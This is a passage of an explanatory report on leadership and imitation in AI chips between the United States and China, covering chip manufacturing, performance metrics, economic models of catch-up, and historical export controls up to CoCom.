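# Leader and imitator in AI hardware: the competition between the United States and China

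## What do "leader" and "imitator" mean in AI hardware?

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. Like other chips, it is a piece of silicon with billions of transistors, which are tiny switches that turn on and off. Designers arrange these switches to do many multiplications and additions at once on large tables of numbers, because that arithmetic makes up most of the work of a chatbot or an image generator. Older or general-purpose chips can do the same job, but *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, estimates that using them costs tens to thousands of times as much.

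The best-known AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company Nvidia. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, and the Chinese company Huawei sells a line called Ascend. The United States and its allies make the best AI chips and the best machines for manufacturing them. China buys what it can, rents computing power abroad and is building its own industry. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

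### Leaders, followers and imitators

The leader in a technology is the country or firm whose version is the best in use at a given time. This excludes prototypes and planned products, because many of them are delayed. A follower is any country or firm behind the leader. An imitator is a follower that advances mainly by copying or adapting what the leader has already shown to work.

A follower can also leapfrog, which means overtaking the leader by adopting a newer technology instead of retracing the leader's steps. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Chinese carmakers such as BYD, which came to lead in electric vehicles without mastering the combustion engine, and Huawei, which grew into a telecommunications giant by backing internet telephony over traditional switching.

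Which company counts as the leader can depend on the type of arithmetic being measured. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared each year's top chips from Nvidia and its American rivals. In 2025, AMD's top chip beat Nvidia's by 12% on 16-bit arithmetic and by a factor of about 63 on the 64-bit arithmetic that some scientific computing needs, but Nvidia led by a factor of seven on 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers still saw no serious threat to Nvidia's position, and they attributed much of its success to its software.

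The labels also fit layers of the industry better than whole countries or even whole firms. Huawei, for example, imitates in only some of its work. According to Epoch AI, its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has hardware support for the style of parallel execution that Nvidia's software depends on. CSIS describes a Huawei prototype of an advanced chip-printing machine that makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of tin, much as the machines of ASML, the Dutch leader, do. Huawei also has a second project, which isn't imitation. According to CSIS, it would produce the same light from a beam of electrons, but it still needs several breakthroughs.

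### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI chip passes through many firms before anyone can run a model on it. These are the main ones.

| Step | Chain behind Nvidia's chips | Chain behind Huawei's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei |
| Manufacture of the processor | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None in production |
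| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Chinese packaging firms such as JCET |
| Software for programmers | CUDA (Nvidia) | CANN (Huawei) |

**Design.** Engineers at Nvidia or Huawei first decide what the chip should do, then write an abstract model of its circuits. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that model into a physical blueprint. A cutting-edge design takes a year or more, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The engineers tailor each design to one manufacturing process, using specifications that the factory supplies, so a designer who loses access to a factory can't just send the same files to another one.

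Nvidia has no factory for its processors, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips, including those of Google, Amazon and AMD, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Huawei relies on SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry.

The raw material is a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The factory coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and washes away part of the coating, leaving the pattern as gaps. It then etches away the material under the gaps. The factory repeats this with new masks and materials, building up layers over hundreds of steps. Because each step treats the whole wafer at once, trillions of transistors form together. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into rectangles called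 dies.

**Lithography** is the printing step, which is done with light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose shorter wavelength prints finer detail. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. They are hard to build. One of them weighs 165 tons, and less than 1% of the energy from its light source reaches the wafer. Partly because of these difficulties, even firms as experienced as Intel once doubted that the method would ever be profitable.

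Export rules bar China from buying EUV machines, so SMIC uses multi-patterning to print finer details with DUV machines. This method splits a dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them on top of each other. SMIC used it to reach a 7-nanometre process in 2022, well beyond what outside experts had thought possible. But each extra exposure takes time, adds expense and creates another chance for error.

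**The process node** is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors, but it no longer matches the size of any part of the chip, so density is the better comparison. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million, so Nvidia's designers have about twice as many transistors to work with on the same area of silicon.

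**Yield** is the share of manufactured chips that work. Flaws occur roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. With D flaws per unit of area, the probability that a die of area A has none is e^(−D×A), which falls exponentially as the die gets larger. Epoch AI applies this to a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips work, then at the same density of flaws only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies, about the size of large AI processors, would work.

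This arithmetic is probably why Huawei used smaller dies in the Ascend 950. The chip contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor contained two of about 665. At the flaw density assumed in the phone example (SMIC doesn't publish the real one), the change would roughly double the yield, from 18% to 35%. The drawback is that each chip contains less silicon.

**High-bandwidth memory**, or HBM, holds the data that the processor works on. A fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle. Manufacturers therefore stack memory dies, run vertical connections through the stack and place it beside the processor, linked by thousands of tiny wires. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory manufacturer, is only beginning to make it in quantity.

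**Packaging** joins these parts into what people call a chip. The processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon full of copper wiring. Packaging once mostly protected the die. Now it also joins several dies into a bigger chip, because a single die can't grow much beyond 850 square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM. China is fairly strong at this step. Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done assembly work for foreign chip companies for decades and have learned from it.

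The next step, **assembly into servers**, partly reverses the usual ranking of Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia links 72 GPUs into one tightly connected rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, and the company plans much larger systems. Huawei needs more chips to do the same work because each one is weaker than Nvidia's. Linking so many is still an engineering achievement, and Epoch AI considers server assembly the area where Huawei is most competitive.

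**Software** determines how much of the hardware's speed users can actually use. Programmers use CUDA to program Nvidia's chips and CANN to program Huawei's. CANN dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Nvidia's advantage partly reinforces itself, because the leading AI companies push its chips to their limits and run into bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixes in its next software version or chip.

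### Whose lead is it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office in charge of export controls, calls the United States "the global leader in advanced computing" in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is clearly right for chip design and software, but the leader in manufacturing is a company in Taiwan, and American designers are its customers. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, and two of the three big HBM makers are South Korean. Japanese firms also matter, though they are less visible. DISCO makes machines that grind wafers thin and cut them up, and Tokyo Electron makes machines that etch the vertical channels in stacked chips.

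American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA also hold strong positions in manufacturing equipment. But "the American lead" is shorthand for a lead that belongs to firms in several countries, and Washington can't manage all of it alone. For example, Epoch AI lists Lam Research's machine for etching those vertical channels as subject to export controls, but Tokyo Electron's as free of them.

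### Putting a number on a chip

American export rules need a single figure for how powerful a chip is, and the one they use is total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

MAC is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. The b is the length in bits of the numbers involved.

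Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That rating already counts multiplications and additions separately, so it doesn't need to be doubled, and the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers the H100 performs half as many operations, 989 trillion per second, but 989 × 16 also comes to about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from looking twice as powerful just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. If the results differ between bit lengths, the rules use the highest. They also exclude the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data, which advertised figures often include.

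TPP suits regulators, but a figure like 15,800 means little to most people. To count large quantities of chips, Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s with the same rated computing performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about half a million. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

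TPP and the H100-equivalent usually rank chips alike, since a chip's speed tends to double when the numbers it processes have half as many bits. Both measure only arithmetic, so they leave out the same other aspects of a chip's performance.

Memory is the most serious omission. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor dies, so they have the same TPP and the same value in H100-equivalents. But one moves 1.6 terabytes per second between memory and processor, and the other moves 4. This makes them very different products for work that requires constant reading from memory, such as producing a chatbot's answer word by word. The faster version roughly matches the H100 in memory speed while doing half the arithmetic, so the H100-equivalent understates Huawei's performance on this kind of work. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy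 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) addresses the same problem by setting a ceiling on memory speed alongside the one on TPP.

H100-equivalents also leave out networking. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei's planned system of 8,192 chips can't offer that, and its performance will depend on where in the network the busiest chips sit. Yet it counts as about 4,100 H100-equivalents however well its network performs. Epoch AI has since built an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

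Software can change the output of identical hardware severalfold. Epoch AI cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis on a single type of Nvidia rack, where each GPU produced 1,920 tokens (word fragments) per second with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another. Ratings based on hardware specifications don't capture this difference. Because CANN is well behind CUDA, Epoch AI judges that Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their ratings in H100-equivalents suggest.

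## Why is following often cheaper than leading, and when is it not?

A leader pays for its failed designs as well as the one that works. A follower knows from the start that a working design is possible, and usually has an example to study. Nobody seriously disputes that this saves money, but economists disagree about how much it saves and what a follower must already have to benefit.

### The advantages of backwardness

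The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the classic argument in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He thought Marx was half right to claim that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. Germany did follow England's road in the nineteenth century, but latecomers also industrialised at a different speed and in a different way, because they were late. They could borrow technology, often in its newest form, but struggled to pay for it, since modern plants were large and capital was scarce. So they relied on institutions that England had largely managed without, such as investment banks in Germany and the state in Russia. The further behind a country was, the more coercive and comprehensive these institutions tended to be.

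Being behind can't be enough for rapid growth, or the poorest countries would always grow fastest. Moses Abramovitz argued in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) that a follower also needs the "social capability" to use what it copies, which includes people's education and technical skill, and firms, banks and public institutions that can finance and run large modern enterprises. A country has the most room for rapid growth when its technology is backward but its social capability is high. Abramovitz also expected catch-up to slow as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to copy.

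Social capability is hard to measure, so Abramovitz used years of schooling as a rough stand-in. The explanation can also become circular if the only evidence that a country had social capability is that it caught up. The idea is more useful for a single industry, where one can look for particular skills. Chinese packaging firms, for example, had decades of contract work to learn from, while no Chinese firm has yet put an EUV lithography machine into production.

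### Krugman's model of invention and copying

In *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, Paul Krugman (1979) used simple algebra to model a leader that invents new goods and a follower that only copies them.

Let N be the number of goods that only the leader can make, S the number that both countries can make, and n the total, N + S. Each year the leader adds i × n new goods. In the same year the follower learns to make a fraction t of the leader's exclusive goods, which moves t × N goods into the shared group. The total therefore grows at rate i, and the shared group grows at rate t × N / S. The mix of goods stops changing when these two rates are equal:

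t × N / S = i, so N / S = i / t

The ratio of the leader's exclusive goods to shared goods settles at i / t wherever it starts. If the ratio is above that level, the shared group grows faster than the total and the ratio falls. If it is below, the ratio rises. The follower eventually copies every good, after 1 / t years on average, but the leader stays ahead indefinitely because it keeps adding new ones.

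The ratio also determines wages. Labour is the only input in the model, and one worker makes one unit of any good their country knows how to make. Competition pushes the price of each good down to the wage of the worker who makes it. As long as the follower's wages are lower, it takes over production of every good it has learned to make, and the leader produces only the goods that only it knows how to make.

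Call the leader's wage divided by the follower's w. The leader's goods then cost w times as much as the follower's, and buyers take w^(−ε) times as many units of each. The exponent ε measures how readily buyers switch to cheaper goods. Finally, everyone in both countries has to find work. If L is the leader's workforce divided by the follower's, this means:

L = (N / S) × w^(−ε), so w = ((i / t) / L)^(1/ε)

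*Technology and Trade*, a survey of the field by Grossman and Helpman (1994), gives the same relation between wages, goods and workforces. The relation holds only while w is above 1. Otherwise the leader's workers could compete in the older goods too, and wages in the two countries would be equal.

Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that the workforces are equal (L = 1), ε is 2, and each year the leader adds 20% more goods while the follower learns to make 10% of the goods that only the leader makes. An export control then halves the rate of copying. The table shows the long-run outcome for different effects of the control on the leader's rate of invention.

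| Case | i | t | Exclusive goods per shared good (i / t) | Leader's wage relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| Control slows copying only | 20% | 5% | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| Lost sales also slow invention a little | 15% | 5% | 3.0 | 1.73 |
| Lost sales slow invention a lot | 8% | 5% | 1.6 | 1.26 |

A control raises the leader's relative wage only if it slows copying by a larger percentage than it slows invention. In the last row, it slows invention by the larger percentage, so the leader's relative wage is lower than it would be with no control.

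A higher relative wage also doesn't necessarily mean a higher standard of living, because the leader's workers buy the follower's goods. With ε at 2, their purchasing power is proportional to N + S × w. Halving t alone raises it by only about 5% in this example, while the follower's workers lose about 25%, so most of the leader's relative gain comes from the follower's loss. If t falls below about 3.4%, further restriction makes the leader's workers poorer too, since they have to make goods that the follower could have made more cheaply. As t approaches zero, their purchasing power falls to about 12% below its level with no control. This fits Helpman's 1993 result, reported by Grossman and Helpman, that the leader must gain from faster transfer, at least if transfer is slow to begin with.

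Slower invention does more lasting damage. In the long run, purchasing power in this example grows at rate i, so a fall in i from 20% to 15% lowers both countries' growth by about 5 percentage points in every later year. In the third row of the table, less than a year of slower growth would cancel the leader's gain from the control. A government may still accept that loss for military reasons, which the model leaves out. One that cares mainly about relative position will also judge these results differently from one that cares about income.

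Krugman's i and t are fixed numbers, so a government can't use the model to predict how much they would change. Trade barriers may not even reduce research. In *Innovation, Diffusion, and Trade*, Eaton and Kortum (2006) found that without any diffusion of technology, countries devote the same share of resources to research regardless of trade barriers. Results about who gains from copying also depend on the model. In *Globalization of Production and the Technology Transfer Paradox*, a leader can benefit from unpaid imitation, but only if the follower's workforce is small enough relative to the leader's. China's workforce is several times larger than America's, so the United States has little reason to rely on that result.

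A related model of Krugman's from 1986, also in Grossman and Helpman's survey, shows why the same delay hurts more in some industries than in others. It assumes that a follower trails by a fixed calendar lag, meaning the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If the technology improves at a continuous rate g, the performance gap, or the ratio between the two at one moment, is:

performance gap = e^(g × lag)

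A follower with a two-year lag is only about 4% behind in an industry that improves by 2% a year, but almost a factor of two behind in one that improves by 35% a year. The leader's advantage is therefore largest in the goods that improve fastest, such as AI chips. If progress at the frontier slowed, that advantage would shrink even if the follower stayed two years behind.

### Why a leader may keep the old technology

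In Krugman's 1979 model, the follower never overtakes the leader because it can only copy what already exists. The same is true in other models of pure imitation, so overtaking requires some other mechanism. *Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Brunet and Hager, 2020) explains that if productivity has an upper limit at the start, imitation eventually stops because the imitators gather at the frontier and have nobody left to copy.

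Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, proposed a mechanism that works through wages. Their model has two countries, called Britain and the United States, and two sectors, food and manufacturing. Manufacturers become more productive with experience, but by less and less as a technology matures. Firms learn from others in their own country but not from firms abroad. Britain starts with a large lead in manufacturing, so it does all the manufacturing and gains all the experience. As long as the technology stays the same, its lead keeps growing.

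Then a new technology arrives. It will be better than the old one in the end, but nobody has any experience with it. Suppose that an experienced British worker makes 10 units an hour with the old technology, that anyone could make 5 with the new one, and that British wages are three times American wages. If the American wage is 1, the cost of a unit is the wage divided by output:

- Britain with the old technology: 3 / 10 = 0.30
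- Britain with the new technology: 3 / 5 = 0.60
- United States with the new technology: 1 / 5 = 0.20

A British manufacturer that switched to the new technology would double its costs. An American manufacturer can enter the market with it at once, even though its workers produce half as much as British workers. American firms then improve quickly with experience because they are on the steep early part of the new technology's learning curve, while British firms improve little because they are on the flat end of the old one. If the new technology is good enough, American productivity passes Britain's.

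Each British firm is acting rationally when it keeps the old technology. Because experience spreads to every firm in the country, a firm that switched early would bear the losses and share the benefit with its rivals. Even if it expected all its rivals to switch immediately, it would do better to wait until the new technology became cheaper and then join them. Since every firm makes the same calculation, none switches. A well-informed government could improve on this by paying firms to adopt the new technology early.

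This assumption about shared experience fits AI hardware only partly. ASML and Nvidia are so dominant that they keep much of what they learn, which gives them a reason to accept early losses on a promising technology. Brezis and colleagues contrast their model with research on such dominant firms, which can still fall behind for a different reason. A monopolist already earns profits from its old product, so a replacement brings it less new profit than it would bring a newcomer. The monopolist would still innovate first under complete certainty, but uncertainty can make the newcomer more likely to do so.

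In the model, leapfrogging also happens only if the wage difference is large, the new technology looks unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old technology helps little with the new one, and the new one eventually proves much better. Chinese work on making EUV light from a beam of electrons might meet some of these conditions. But a factory with a new light source would still have to coat, etch, measure and package its wafers, and TSMC's experience with those steps would remain useful.

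The condition about wages looks like the weakest fit for chipmaking, where expensive machines matter more than cheap labour, but an export control could take its place. Brezis and colleagues don't model export controls, but the same reasoning applies. A follower adopts an unproven technology when it beats the follower's own next-best option. A Chinese foundry that can't buy EUV machines would compare a new printing method with multi-patterning on DUV machines, which is slow and error-prone, rather than with ASML's best machines. A ban therefore makes risky alternatives more attractive in China than in Taiwan, though whether any of them works depends on the engineering.

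### What imitation costs in practice

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the best-known measurements of imitation costs in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). Using data from firms, they compared the cost of developing 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries with the cost of imitating them. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long.

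Copying was cheaper on average but still costly, and the cost varied widely. In about half of the cases, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original innovation. In roughly one case in seven it cost at least as much, usually because the innovator had know-how that the imitator had to work out for itself. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%, and rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

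These figures are old and cover products much simpler than an AI processor. The firms involved could also buy the same equipment as the innovator, so the 65% is a poor forecast for Huawei or SMIC. The spread is more informative because it suggests that the cost of copying depends less on legal protection than on how much of the knowledge is visible in the product.

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), by Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon, estimates a model in which Intel and AMD each set today's price and invest in tomorrow's product, taking into account what the other will do. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) survey models of this type in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*. In Goettler and Gordon's model, a firm's success in innovation can depend on how far it is behind the best processor on the market. They estimate that a dollar of research produces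 more improvement for a firm that is behind than for one at the frontier, which helps explain how AMD stayed close to Intel with a much smaller research budget.

Their other main result is an estimate that processors would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, although higher prices would have cost consumers about $12 billion a year. Because processors last for years, Intel would still have had to compete with the Intel chips that people already owned, and it would have earned more from each improvement. In terms of Krugman's model, removing a rival slightly raised i. But an export control also removes customers, which the estimate doesn't cover.

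AMD also had two advantages that Chinese firms lack, as it held a licence to Intel's instruction set and no government stopped it from buying the best manufacturing equipment. Its experience shows how cheaply a follower can catch up when it is inside the leader's own industrial system.

### When know-how is hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), an article about weapons by the international security scholars Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that following has become much harder than the older theory implies. A modern weapon has so many parts, interacting in so many ways, that a small mismatch can ruin the whole. Engineers learn to prevent this through years of trial and error, and much of what they learn is tacit, meaning that they can use it but couldn't fully write it down. This knowledge resides in teams and routines, so a spy can steal a drawing of a jet engine without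 learning how to make the engine last. The article contrasts imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's new battleships, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive espionage.

If they are right, Gerschenkron's advantage was large in the age of steel and has been shrinking since. Abramovitz's condition has become more demanding, because a country now needs specialised industrial experience as well as schools and banks. Chip manufacturing seems to fit this description even better than fighter aircraft. A factory must carry out hundreds of steps in sequence, and a process that looks sound in design can still yield too few working chips to be profitable.

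However, a follower doesn't need to reproduce the leader's product if it can do the same job some other way. An Ascend chip doesn't match an Nvidia chip, but a customer who wants a trained model can connect more of them. This takes more electricity and effort, which matters less to a government that wants independence than to a company that wants profit. This kind of substitution is harder with fighter aircraft, because several mediocre ones can't do the job of one stealthy one.

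A follower can also get some tacit knowledge by buying machines that were built with it. SMIC didn't have to learn how to build a DUV scanner before it made 7-nanometre chips, because it had bought scanners from abroad that contained the leader's know-how. This is also why controls on manufacturing equipment can do more than controls on finished chips. A firm that can no longer buy the machine also has to acquire the experience of the company that makes it.

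Imitation can also build the missing experience. Jee and Hötte (2025), in *From catch-up to frontier*, studied this in South Korea, which for decades has granted "utility models", a lesser kind of patent for small improvements and adaptations. They took Korean applicants' American patents as a sign of work at the world frontier and traced which ones built on earlier Korean utility models. The ones that did drew more citations from later inventors and contributed more to value added in Korea relative to value added abroad. Modest adaptations of foreign technology seem to have prepared Korean firms for original work.

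This is a correlation in a country that chose its industries carefully. Jee and Hötte emphasise technologies with short cycles, in which products go out of date quickly and a latecomer has less old knowledge to master. Korean utility models also exclude manufacturing processes and materials. The evidence therefore applies more to products than to the process knowledge that keeps a chip factory's yield high, where Gilli and Gilli's argument is strongest.

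### A follower with two sources of progress

These theories tend to treat the follower as either a copier or an innovator, when most real followers are both. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines the two in a model of a leading and a following AI power. It concerns the capability of AI models and not of chips, but the same arithmetic works for any technology. In its simplest form, the follower's progress each month is:

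a + δ × G

Here a is the progress the follower makes through its own research, G is the gap between its capability and the leader's, and δ is the share of that gap closed each month by diffusion, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader. Diffusion helps the follower most when the gap is wide and less as the gap closes, much as Abramovitz expected.

Suppose that the leader stops completely. The follower then catches up after this many months:

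ln(1 + δ × G / a) / δ

The follower's catch-up time is longer than its original calendar lag, because diffusion stops helping before the follower has caught up and the remaining progress depends on its own research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a lag of about six months and a catch-up time of about twelve. For both to be true, roughly 80% of the follower's initial progress has to come from diffusion. That percentage is derived from these two figures rather than measured, and it is sensitive to the lag. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lag implies 94%, and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

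In the fuller version of the model, the follower's own research also depends on its compute, the computing power it has available for AI. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader takes 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch up with a leader that has halted. This is the clearest reason in the model for a leader to care about hardware, because a shortage of chips can slow the follower's own research even if ideas still cross the border freely.

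A leader that keeps moving at a steady speed v will see the gap settle at a fixed size:

G = (v − a) / δ

As long as v is greater than a, the follower never overtakes the leader, however well it copies. If a is greater than v, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless one of them reaches the end of the race first. Diffusion affects only how far behind the follower trails.

The same formula can express the dispute over export controls, again with invented numbers. If the leader advances by 10 points a month, the follower advances by 4 through its own research, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month, the gap settles at 60 points. A control that halves diffusion to 5% doubles the gap to 120. But if the leader loses so much revenue that its speed drops from 10 to 7, the gap returns to 60. It also returns to 60 if the leader stays at 10 but the follower responds to the control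 by raising its own research from 4 to 7. If both happened at once, the gap would shrink towards zero.

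## What happened when earlier leaders restricted exports of their technology?

Evidence on how far export controls slow copying comes from leaders that tried them. Britain restricted the export of textile machines and the emigration of people who could build them. The United States and its allies restricted exports of computers and machine tools during the Cold War, and in 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for China's fastest supercomputer. In each case something else also affected the follower, such as a war, a planned economy or an existing chip programme.

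### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

In the early eighteenth century the financier John Law recruited 200 to 300 people from Britain, counting wives and apprentices, to work in France. In 1719 Parliament responded with a law against enticing skilled workers abroad. Parliament banned exports of some tools in 1750, and by 1786 it had added cotton and linen machinery, metalworking tools, and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery. During the wars with France, a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. Anyone caught exporting a banned machine could lose it, be fined £200 and spend a year in prison.

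Enforcement was weak. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, examined the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort, and found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable. Port officials could not reliably tell a skilled spinner from a labourer. Smugglers hid machines in mixed packages and sent them to small ports such as Rye, where fishermen took them across the Channel. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a commentary on Jeremy's study, exporters could buy insurance against discovery. The Board also granted many exemptions, and Boulton and Watt kept exporting steam engines during the wars.

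In 1824 Parliament let artisans emigrate but kept the ban on exporting machines, because textile manufacturers opposed lifting it. The free-trade MP Joseph Hume thought Britain would do better to export the machines and keep the workmen. Over the next 18 years the Board of Trade received 2,098 applications to export machinery and refused only about 10% of them. Parliament repealed the machinery ban in 1843. By then workshops on the Continent and in the United States were making more of their own machines.

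France had responded to the bans by paying for spies, smuggled machines and, above all, skilled people. About 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers moved there between 1710 and 1800. One of them, John Holker, was a Lancashire soldier who had fled to France after fighting for the Jacobites. He brought over workers and introduced the spinning jenny and the water frame, two of the machines behind Britain's lead in cotton.

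France got spinning machines but still lagged behind Britain. In 1790 it had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain about 18,000, according to *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015). More than a decade later, French machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London. Juhász attributes part of this to the bans, because the French could get blueprints and a few experts, but not the large numbers of machines and workers that would have brought practical experience.

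The iron industry suggests how long such experience takes to spread. Georges Dufaud, a French ironmaster, visited Wales in 1817, when British iron technology was probably about 35 years ahead of French. From 1820 he brought over some fifty British workers, mostly puddlers, who refined iron by stirring it in a furnace. In 1829 he told a government inquiry that his French puddlers earned less than the British ones but cost him more, because they burned more fuel and wasted more iron. He expected French workers' children to become as good as the British, since they would grow up with the work.

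It is hard to say how much the bans added to these lags. Britain stayed ahead for decades after repeal, so its lead didn't depend on the bans alone. The gap did narrow; German coal output, for example, rose from an eighth of Britain's in 1820 to a third in 1870. But the end of the wars, the spread of railways and the growth of local training also helped to narrow it, and nobody has separated their effects from those of repeal.

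### What the Napoleonic blockade did for French cotton

The best measurement from this period concerns a restriction that the follower, France, imposed on itself. In 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the Continent. His navy couldn't seal off the Mediterranean, so British merchants rerouted their trade through the south. British yarn became much harder to get in northern France, while access in the south changed less. Juhász used this difference to test whether protection from British competition helped French spinners.

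The measure of protection was each region's effective distance to London along the routes that merchants were using, with a kilometre by sea counted as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average rose from 379 kilometres before the wars to 1,055 during the blockade. Juhász then compared 88 regions of the French Empire in 1803 and 1812 with this equation:

spindles per 1,000 people = region effect + year effect + γ × ln(distance to London)

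The region effect controls for any lasting advantage of a place, such as a fast river, and the year effect controls for whatever changed everywhere at once. The estimate of γ is about 33, so a doubling of effective distance was associated with about 23 more spindles per 1,000 people (33 × ln 2). Wool and leather, which faced less British competition and had no comparable new machines, showed no such pattern. Across the Empire, the number of spindles nearly quadrupled, from 380,000 to about 1.4 million.

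The effect also lasted. Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Firms in these regions were more productive thirty years later, and French cotton exports grew substantially after the wars. This is good evidence that temporary protection can help a follower build an industry that survives.

Juhász compares some regions with others, so the study isn't evidence that the blockade made France richer. Some southern spinning firms went bankrupt while the north boomed, and buyers in at least one northern region paid two to three times the pre-blockade London price for ordinary yarn. France also put up tariffs after the wars, so the spinners never faced British competition without protection.

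Banning exports of AI chips has different effects from banning exports of the machines that make them. A US ban on selling Nvidia chips to China works like the blockade, because it removes a superior rival from Huawei's home market. A ban on selling lithography machines works more like Britain's machinery laws. French spinners had a protected market and could also get the machines they needed. Chinese chipmakers have some of that protection but less access to machines, so they can probably gain less than the French did.

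Cotton technology was also advancing quickly. The real price of fine British yarn fell about tenfold in ten years, so rapid progress doesn't by itself make copying hopeless. But a spinning jenny cost only about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and most French firms probably still ran their machines by hand. Many workshops could build a jenny, while only ASML can build an EUV machine. Modern governments can also trace exports far better than the Board of Trade could. The closest parallel is the size of the follower's market, since France had enough customers at home to support a large industry, as China does.

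### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal body through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. It operated from 1949 to 1994. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of weapons-related goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The lists included computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. A related body, ChinCom, applied a stricter embargo to China. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes that embargo as punishment for China's part in the Korean War, since nobody yet saw China as a technological competitor.

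CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government policed its own firms. At first the United States had strong leverage over its allies. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* describes a 1951 law that threatened to cut off American economic aid to any country that didn't cooperate. But Europe and Japan recovered, relations with Moscow improved, and by the 1970s members were making thousands of exceptions a year. They agreed to stop requesting exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

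The target of the controls also changed. In 1976 the Bucy report, written by a Pentagon task force, argued for focusing less on finished products and more on manufacturing know-how, key equipment and complete factories. Congress adopted this approach in 1979. The same reasoning supports controls on chipmaking machines today, though it also makes the list of controlled items much longer.

### Why the Soviet Union copied IBM

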